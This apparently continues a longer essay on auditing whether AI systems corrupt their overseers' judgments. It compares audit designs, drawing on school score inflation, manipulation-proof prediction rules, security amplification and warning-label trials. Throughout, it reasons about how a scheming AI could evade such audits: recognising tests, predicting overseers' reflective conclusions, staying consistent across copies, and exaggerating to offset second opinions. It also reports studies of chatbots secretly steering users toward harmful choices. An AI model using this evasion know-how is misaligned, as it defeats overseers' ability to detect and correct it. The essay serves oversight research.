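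General knowledge of such audits could help a system avoid the transfer signature, because the system could teach its overseers a broad standard. This knowledge would help less if the auditor keeps the cases secret and chooses in advance which kinds of error to look for.

Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem when the auditor tests the AI itself. If the auditor announces a change in the audit to see whether the system's arguments change, a system that recognises the test might deliberately keep them the same. Similarly, a model that rarely manipulates people in a laboratory experiment might do so more often in real work. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in real work if Li and colleagues are right about how often models recognise tests.

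### Predicting what overseers would conclude alone

To avoid the convergence signature deliberately, an AI would have to predict what overseers would conclude after days of independent thought. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues provides a little indirect evidence on whether a persuasive AI was moving people toward views they would have reached anyway. After several months, people who had talked with the AI held almost the same opinions as those who had chatted about something else. The AI had apparently moved most of them away from the view they would otherwise have held, rather than getting them there sooner. But people also forget good arguments, and the comparison group hadn't studied the issues from neutral materials. The researchers also assigned the positions the AI argued for, so the experiment didn't test whether the AI could predict anyone's conclusions.

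Such predictions are probably hard. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's behaviour alone doesn't reveal their goals, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that even philosophers' verdicts depend on the order in which they read the cases. If a panel's conclusion depends on which report it read first, a system can't reliably predict that conclusion without knowing the order.

However, unstable reflection also makes the audit easier to pass. Suppose any two reflecting overseers disagree on 25 plans out of 100. An exposed overseer who differs from one of them on 25 plans then looks normal, so the AI's predictions need to be only about 75% accurate. If reflecting overseers disagree on 5 plans, the predictions need to be about 95% accurate. An auditor can find out how hard the audit is to evade by comparing the reflecting overseers with one another.

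AI overseers may be much easier to predict than human ones. If the overseer and the system it judges are versions of the same model, the system could use its own answer to a question to predict the overseer's.

### Keeping the influence consistent

Older models had trouble staying consistent, even within a single conversation. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people could question GPT-3.5 freely before choosing between two answers. In 72 conversations, the person chose correctly although GPT-3.5 had given the wrong answer when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of those, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer when talking to the person. In another 40, the person got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both.

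The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models, so its contradictions are weak evidence of how well a current system could maintain a misleading argument.

Staying consistent across conversations is a different problem, because overseers may talk with separate copies of a system that have no access to one another's conversations. Suppose each conversation has a 1% chance of including an argument that clashes with the others. The system would get through 100 conversations without a clash 37% of the time, but through 500 less than 1% of the time. However, a clash matters only if someone compares the conversations, and an audit that covers only verdicts could easily miss it.

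Copies of an AI system share the same trained habits, so they can influence overseers without planning or coordinating. Difficulty coordinating is therefore a good reason to doubt that they could carry out a long secret campaign, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could gradually shift overseers' standards.

### Why experts disagree

Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, Akbulut and colleagues compared it with visible manipulation, and Recchia and colleagues studied people who were checking an AI. None tested a persuasive system against a drift audit from start to finish. To do that, researchers would have to follow overseers through weeks of work with an AI and compare their judgments with an earlier snapshot and with those of reference overseers who had reflected. They would also need to tell some of the systems about the audit, to distinguish planned from unplanned evasion.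 The existing experiments support the claim that AI can change people's judgments, sometimes without lowering their average accuracy, but they don't show that a system can tailor its influence to an audit.

Experts disagree about how dangerous AI persuasion is even without a drift audit. Levy and colleagues surveyed eight researchers who had worked on loss of control over AI or on related subjects such as cybersecurity. They asked how much more likely people would be to make a decision that weakened human control if they had access to a scheming AI instead of a non-scheming one. The average answer was an increase of roughly 20 to 30 percentage points, but answers varied widely. For a decision about accepting flawed code, one respondent estimated less than 5 points because they expected AI monitors to find the flaw anyway. Several others estimated more than 30, and one of them expected people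 to trust coding assistants because they are usually reliable.

Respondents who found such scenarios unrealistic tended to focus on practical barriers, such as the difficulty of evading monitors or coordinating many copies of a system over a long time. Those who found them realistic seemed to assume the AI had already overcome these barriers. They pointed out that its arguments might align with market incentives, or that decision-makers might rely on only a few sources of information.

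Some of this disagreement may come from experts answering different questions. Suppose two experts both believe that persuasion would add 40 points if the AI overcame the barriers, and that it has a 10% chance of doing so. One might answer 4 points by factoring in that chance, while the other might answer 40 by assuming the AI succeeds. Levy and colleagues recommend that future surveys state these assumptions explicitly.

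Respondents also disagreed about persuasion itself. For example, some thought an AI could gain a lot of influence by forming an emotional bond with someone, while others doubted it. There were only eight respondents, and only some of them had studied AI persuasion, so the averages are not reliable estimates of the risk.

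## Which audit designs leave the least room for evasion?

An audit probably leaves the least room for evasion when the auditor randomly chooses which overseers work with the AI, selects the test cases only after that work is finished, and keeps the results out of training. Each measure blocks one way of evading the audit, and each has drawbacks. None of them can show that a new standard is wrong if nobody can check it, so developers also need ways to make overseers harder to corrupt or to give the AI less reason to influence them.

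### Drawing the cases after exposure

Suppose an auditor lists 300 research plans in January, the overseer works with the AI until March, and the audit takes place in April. If the list leaks, an AI trying to evade the audit can limit its influence to plans that aren't on the list. If the auditor instead draws the 300 plans at random in April from a pool of several thousand, no list exists to leak while the AI is working with the overseer.

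This design gives a worse snapshot of human overseers, because judging the whole pool in January would take them months. The auditor can draw one random sample in January and another in April, but the samples contain different plans, so some of the difference in judgments will be due to chance. Unexposed overseers need to judge the April sample too. With an AI overseer, the frozen copy can do this.

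Drawing cases late doesn't help against a general change of standard, which affects whatever plans the auditor draws. It also fails if the new cases closely resemble the old ones, a problem schools have had for decades.

### Predictable tests in schools

Many US states judge schools by their pupils' scores on a yearly test. This often produces score inflation, which Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, define as score gains larger than pupils' improvement in the subject would justify. Researchers usually detect it with a second test, called an audit test, which covers similar material but has little or no effect on the school. In the US this is most often the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), for which schools rarely prepare their pupils. The reasoning is the same as for the transfer signature, since a pupil who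 has learned mathematics should do better on both tests.

Gains on state tests often don't carry over to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites some studies that found gains two to six times as large on state tests as on NAEP. In one state, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. In New York, eighth-grade mathematics scores rose nearly seven times as much on the state test in its first three years as on NAEP over the four years spanning that period. The state's education commissioner and the chancellor of its Board of Regents publicly called the results misleading and promised less predictable tests.

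New questions don't prevent inflation if they follow old patterns. Koretz and Béguin treat a score ζ as a function of many elements of performance π, such as solving equations or reading graphs. The weight of element i in the test is

λ_i = ∂ζ/∂π_i

which is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes. Each element also has an importance for the conclusion people want to draw, such as "these pupils are good at mathematics". Teachers can raise scores by concentrating on elements that count for more in the test than they matter for the conclusion.

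Koretz and Béguin describe two ways of doing this. In reallocation, teachers spend less time on topics that the test leaves out. Pupils do improve on the tested topics, but their scores no longer represent the rest of the subject. In coaching, pupils learn incidental features of the test. For example, questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, so one preparation book told pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. They could then answer without understanding the theorem.

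If a drift audit always covers contamination and never animal welfare, developers who use its results to select systems may end up with overseers who judge contamination well and animal welfare badly. If every audit plan follows the same two-page template, overseers may pick up cues that work only for that template.

NAEP, a separate audit test, covers only three grades and doesn't run every year, and pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Overseers might likewise be careless about plans that nobody will carry out. Koretz and Béguin therefore suggest putting audit questions inside the test that counts. Some would cover important material that the test normally omits. Others would cover familiar material in an unfamiliar form, such as a Pythagoras question with a calculator and an answer that isn't a whole number. An auditor could similarly mix unmarked audit plans into an overseer's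 ordinary work. This could also show where judgment has been corrupted. *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability*, the Institute of Education Sciences' description of the research project, notes that built-in questions can be used to trace score inflation to individual schools.

Koretz and colleagues tried built-in audit questions in New York's mathematics tests for three grades, where they already knew that scores were inflated. A low score on an audit question might only mean that the question was hard, so they examined whether the gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions was larger where teachers had more reason to coach, as with pupils who had just missed the proficiency mark the year before. The gap was larger in many of the trials, but in a number of others it was not. In one of the three studies, each pupil answered only four audit questions, and they describe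 their tests as low in statistical power. An auditor who slips four plans into an overseer's workload should expect low statistical power too.

Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, rejects the popular belief that high stakes lead to teaching to the test and so to inflated scores. He traces the argument to the 1980s, when a doctor named John Cannell found that every state using nationally normed tests claimed to be above the national average. Cannell blamed cheating by educators. The remedy depends on how people inflate scores. If they see the questions early, keeping the questions secret and drawing them late should be enough, but if they exploit predictable patterns, the auditor also has to vary those patterns, and a drift audit allows both measures.

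### Secret rules and rules that survive disclosure

Varying the patterns works only until somebody learns how they vary. The alternative is to design a rule assuming people will know it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested this in Kenya with 1,557 people, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. In some weeks the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone whose phone use resembled, for instance, a high earner's. Some participants saw the exact rule, while others learned only what the prize was for.

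An ordinary prediction rule relies on whatever behaviour best predicted income before anyone had a reason to change it. In this case it deducted 0.395 US cents for every text message sent, although people can easily send more or fewer texts. Björkegren and colleagues first measured how easily people change each kind of behaviour, by paying them to change one at a time. They then chose the rule's weights β to make the error small after people had responded. In simplified form, they minimised the sum over all participants of

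[y − β₀ − β′(x + C⁻¹β)]²

where y is the correct payment, β₀ is a constant, x is the person's normal behaviour and C is the cost of changing it. The term C⁻¹β is the change in behaviour that the rule itself will cause. The resulting rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text. The reward for each outgoing call, which is costlier to fake, hardly changed (0.542 cents instead of 0.625).

Across all the traits tested, revealing the ordinary rule raised its typical error by 23%, from $4.00 to $4.93. The robust rule's error was $4.31 when participants could see it, only 8% worse than the ordinary rule kept secret. The robust rule also did slightly better than the ordinary rule when both were secret, so an organisation can use a robust rule and still not publish it. The comparison is fairly small, with 216 to 252 weekly results for each disclosed rule.

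A drift audit should rely less on measures that a system can shift without improving anyone's judgment. A system can probably produce transfer to near-copies of discussed plans easily, but correct verdicts on experiments whose results won't arrive until next month are much harder to fake. Nobody has measured how hard such measures are for AI systems to shift, and the difficulty would change with each new system. Expert guesses might help a little. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, from researchers to online workers, to predict how participants would respond. The difficulty estimates implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured values, but the estimates were too low.

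### Deciding by lot who works with the AI

If overseers choose whether to use the AI, those who do may have been more lenient to begin with. If the AI chooses which plans to discuss, it can pick ones whose lessons happen to apply to other plans. Randomising both choices removes these problems. Suppose an organisation has 60 overseers and ten topics. Half of the overseers, chosen at random, work without the AI, and each of the others discusses five topics with it, drawn at random for each person. The auditor can then compare discussed topics with undiscussed ones, and overseers who used the AI with those who did not, as in the running example.

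This design leaves half of the overseers without a tool that may be useful. The organisation can reduce this drawback by eventually giving everyone access, in random order. The design fails if the groups influence each other, for example through shared guidelines.

It also takes a lot of people. To detect a change in the approval rate from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, testing at the 5% level, an auditor needs about

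n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent judgments in each group. From a baseline of 50%, that is about 1,560 for a shift of 5 percentage points and 385 for a shift of 10. For the 18-point shift on undiscussed plans in the running example, about 113 would do.

But one overseer's judgments aren't independent, because a strict reviewer tends to be strict about every plan. If each overseer judges m plans and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same person, the auditor needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgments as if they were independent. The table uses ρ = 0.05 only as an illustration, because nobody has published a figure for overseers of AI.

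| Plans judged by each overseer | Overseers per group for a 5-point shift | Overseers per group for a 10-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 385 |
| 20 | 153 | 38 |
| 100 | 93 | 23 |
| Unlimited | 78 | 20 |

Beyond a certain point, having each overseer judge more plans hardly helps, and the auditor needs more overseers. An organisation with 20 overseers, ten in each group, could reliably detect only a shift of about 15 points or more, even if each of them judged 100 plans. A smaller shift would probably go undetected even without any effort to evade the audit. Approval rates recorded before exposure can reduce the number of overseers needed. If they have a correlation of 0.7 with the rates after exposure, adjusting for them removes about half of the variation between overseers. Comparisons within the same person, such as between discussed and undiscussed topics, also need fewer overseers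 because each person's general strictness cancels out.

When the overseers are AIs, the auditor has to expose many copies of the model separately, each to its own set of conversations. A single copy can judge 10,000 plans in an afternoon, but all of those verdicts show only the effect of the conversations that copy had. Even with many copies, the result applies to just one model.

### Several panels that never meet

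A single panel of reflecting reference overseers may be given slanted materials, or one member may win over the rest. Both problems are easier to spot with several panels, provided that they get their materials from different people, read them in different orders and don't communicate with each other.

Agreement between a few panels is weak evidence that a question has a clear answer. If the question were a toss-up, three panels would agree unanimously 25% of the time, five panels 6% of the time and eight panels less than 1% of the time. A panel that discusses its answers counts as one opinion, however many members it has. Eight panels of five people, each working for a week, would take 200 person-days, so an auditor would use them only for the most important questions. Where the panels split, the auditor can still count how often exposed overseers choose the answer that benefits the AI,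 as in the earlier 20-question example.

Panels of AI models are cheaper, but the models may all fail together. Christiano points out that if a clever argument can turn one copy of a person against the group's purpose, it will turn ten copies who are shown it. The same applies to ten copies of a model.

An organisation could also show the panels' conclusions to overseers as a second opinion while they are still deciding. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model how an adviser would respond. The adviser wants the decision to land on a target r. With probability p, the decision-maker also consults a second source, whose answer S the adviser can predict. The decision-maker takes both answers at face value and averages them according to how much they trust each. The adviser's expected loss, measured as the squared distance between the decision and the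 target, is

L = p(1 − p)t² (r − S)² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

where t is the trust in the second source relative to everything else. The loss is zero when the decision-maker never consults the second source and also when they always do. It is highest in between, at p = 1 − 1/(t + 2).

Suppose the AI wants an overseer to put a plan's chance of success at 70%, while the second opinion is 50%. The overseer trusts the AI and the second opinion equally and has no prior view.

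| Second opinion consulted | The AI's figure | Overseer's estimate without it | Overseer's estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 70% | – |
| Half of the time | 74% | 74% | 62% |
| Two-thirds of the time | 77% | 77% | 63% |
| Always | 90% | – | 70% |

If the overseer always consults the second source, the AI can exaggerate by exactly the amount needed to reach its target. Unpredictable consultation prevents this because no single figure works both with and without the second source. When p is two-thirds, the AI misses its target by nearly 7 points either way. This seems to favour unannounced second opinions.

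However, making the AI miss its target protects the overseer very little. If 50% is the right answer, the overseer's average estimate is still about 68% when p is two-thirds, compared with 70% when the AI fully succeeds. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the target can also be the truth. If 70% is right and the second opinion is wrong, unpredictable consultation makes an honest adviser's help less accurate. Not knowing the second opinion would weaken the AI more. The AI in the model predicts that opinion perfectly, which is reasonable for a public chatbot but much less so for a panel whose conclusions stay sealed. If the AI could only guess the panel's view, it couldn't offset that view exactly even if overseers always consulted the panel. An organisation should therefore put more effort into keeping the panels' conclusions from the AI than into making consultations unpredictable.

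### Handling the results

Keeping audit results out of training removes the most direct source of Goodhart pressure, but developers then can't use some of their best information about what went wrong. They can recover part of that information by randomly splitting the cases in half, using one half to find and fix faults and saving the other for the final audit. Each half has to be large enough on its own, so this roughly doubles the number of judgments needed.

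The separation weakens with each attempt if developers can keep retrying the audit. Suppose a corrupting system has a 20% chance of passing only because of which cases the auditor happens to draw. If the developers make small changes that leave the corruption in place and request a new audit each time, the system's chance of passing at least once is 67% over five audits and 89% over ten. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance and publish how many each system needed.

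Requiring a system to pass tests for all three signatures may help a lot or not at all, depending, as with repeated audits, on whether the tests make the same errors. Suppose each test has the pass rates from the earlier example, 95% for harmless systems and 20% for corrupting ones. If the errors are independent, the probability that a passing system is corrupting falls to 0.1%. If the same corrupting systems pass every test, while harmless systems still fail independently, the probability is 2.5%, slightly worse than the 2.3% from a single test because harmless systems fail more often.

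Evasion is probably possible but limited, because a system that avoids the transfer signature is more likely to show the accuracy signature, unless it affects only standards nobody can check.

In this example, however, 14% of harmless systems would fail at least one test. The real share could be much higher, since even the accurate conversations about conspiracy theories produced a transfer ratio of only about 0.3. The auditor can loosen each test until 95% of harmless systems pass all three, but then each test catches fewer corrupting systems.

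### Breaking questions into pieces too small to corrupt

Other measures try to prevent corruption instead of detecting it. Christiano's security amplification splits a difficult question among many people, or many AI copies, so that nobody sees enough of it to encounter a corrupting argument. A reviewer might only answer "Does this control detect mould?" without reading the AI's persuasive 40-page case for the plan.

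Christiano makes this more precise with a measure of complexity. He imagines producing questions at random by some method that isn't trying to do harm, and defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability of producing it. A question that would come up once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits. Suppose the simplest attack on a person has complexity k_A, and the group can break every question into pieces simpler than that. By definition, none of the pieces can then be an attack. If the group as a whole is harder to attack than its members, one could build groups out of groups until the simplest attack was too complex for anyone to find.

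A piece is simpler than the original question if it could have come from many different questions. "When did this happen?" could be part of a question about the Great Depression or the Spanish flu, so it reveals little about the original. Christiano calculates that if each question splits into 16 pieces, each piece must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original.

It isn't clear how simple a question must be to be safe. Christiano estimated that one person could test about 200,000 questions a year at 30 seconds each. He felt fairly comfortable assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, and quite uncomfortable assuming it for 10³⁰. These were intuitions, and he expected somebody to find a better definition of complexity. He also warned that a group can go wrong even if every member behaves well, because some ideas may survive and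 spread for bad reasons.

*Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a reply to the proposal, objects that people can't use much of what they know unless they see the whole problem. A fluent speaker of French can translate a sentence but can't fully explain how, so a group in which each person sees only one word would have to fall back on a dictionary. According to the post, understanding what somebody wants is a similar skill, so reviewers who saw only fragments would take instructions too literally and often miss ambiguity in requests. Larger pieces would let reviewers use the skill again but could also contain something that corrupts them. Learning the skill from outside experts wouldn't avoid this trade-off, because the questions put to them would also have to be either small or risky.

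One commenter on the post argued that a group limited to small questions might reliably try to help and still be bad at it, and was unsure whether any size of question would make the group both well-meaning and competent enough. Another reply asked whether the AI prevents its user from correcting it. An AI that hacks a bank because it doesn't know its user would object is incompetent, but the reply considered it worse if the AI hides the hack so that the user can't stop it.

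For research plans, an organisation could measure part of this trade-off. If reviewers who read whole plans judge 80% of the checkable ones correctly, and reviewers who see only fragments judge 70% correctly, then using fragments lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. The organisation could then use fragments only where corruption would do the most harm.

### Removing the reward for influence

Developers can also change what they reward. In 2022, Carroll and other researchers proposed doing this for recommender systems. Developers would use past data to predict how a recommender would change its users' preferences, then penalise it for pushing those preferences outside a range the developers considered safe, such as one based on how users would have changed without the recommender. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged.

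Applied to overseers, the penalty would grow with the predicted gap between their judgments and those of unexposed reference overseers. This discourages honest teaching as much as corruption unless someone can specify in advance which changes are good. It also trains the system against a prediction of the drift audit's result, so the system may learn to exploit errors in that prediction.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, also in 2022, proposed excluding the influence from the reward. They treat some parts of the world, such as a person's opinions, as too delicate for an AI to use as a means to an end, and reward the AI only for effects that don't pass through those parts. In the running example, developers could reward the AI according to how the overseer would have judged a plan before any exposure to the AI. Persuading the present overseer would then not increase the reward, so the AI could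 do better only by drafting better plans.

This removes the AI's incentive to influence overseers but does not stop it from influencing them. An AI that has picked up manipulative habits from human writing could keep them, because it would not be penalized for them. Developers also have to estimate what the overseer would have thought, and the AI may find plans that the estimate rates too highly. If they use a frozen copy of the overseer's judgment, the AI will keep being rewarded for matching old mistakes even after the present overseer has corrected them.

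### Warning overseers as it happens

People can resist manipulation much better if someone points it out during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had 488 people in the US ask Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice on topics such as managing money. The model had instructions to secretly steer them towards something harmful, like risky investments. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could open a reply to see the relevant phrase, the tactic's name and the motive behind it.

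Belief moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal without the labels and 3.3 points with them, or 78% less, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants who saw the labels also considered the AI less ethical and its advice more biased, although their willingness to follow the advice fell less than their trust did. They rarely confronted the AI. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives.

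The labels were accurate because Smith and colleagues had the AI choose a tactic and a motive before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. When they tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with either. A system trying to corrupt its overseers can't be relied on to label its own tactics, and a system that influences them through unplanned habits may have no plan to display. Smith and colleagues also measured beliefs in a single session, so they don't know whether people would start to ignore the labels after weeks of use.

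Every participant talked with a manipulative AI, so the trial can't show whether the warning labels reduce only corruption or all persuasion. If the labels reduced all influence by 78%, an overseer who should have become 20 points more lenient after learning something true would move by only about 4. Researchers could test this by adding the same labels to conversations with an honest AI and measuring how much people still learn.
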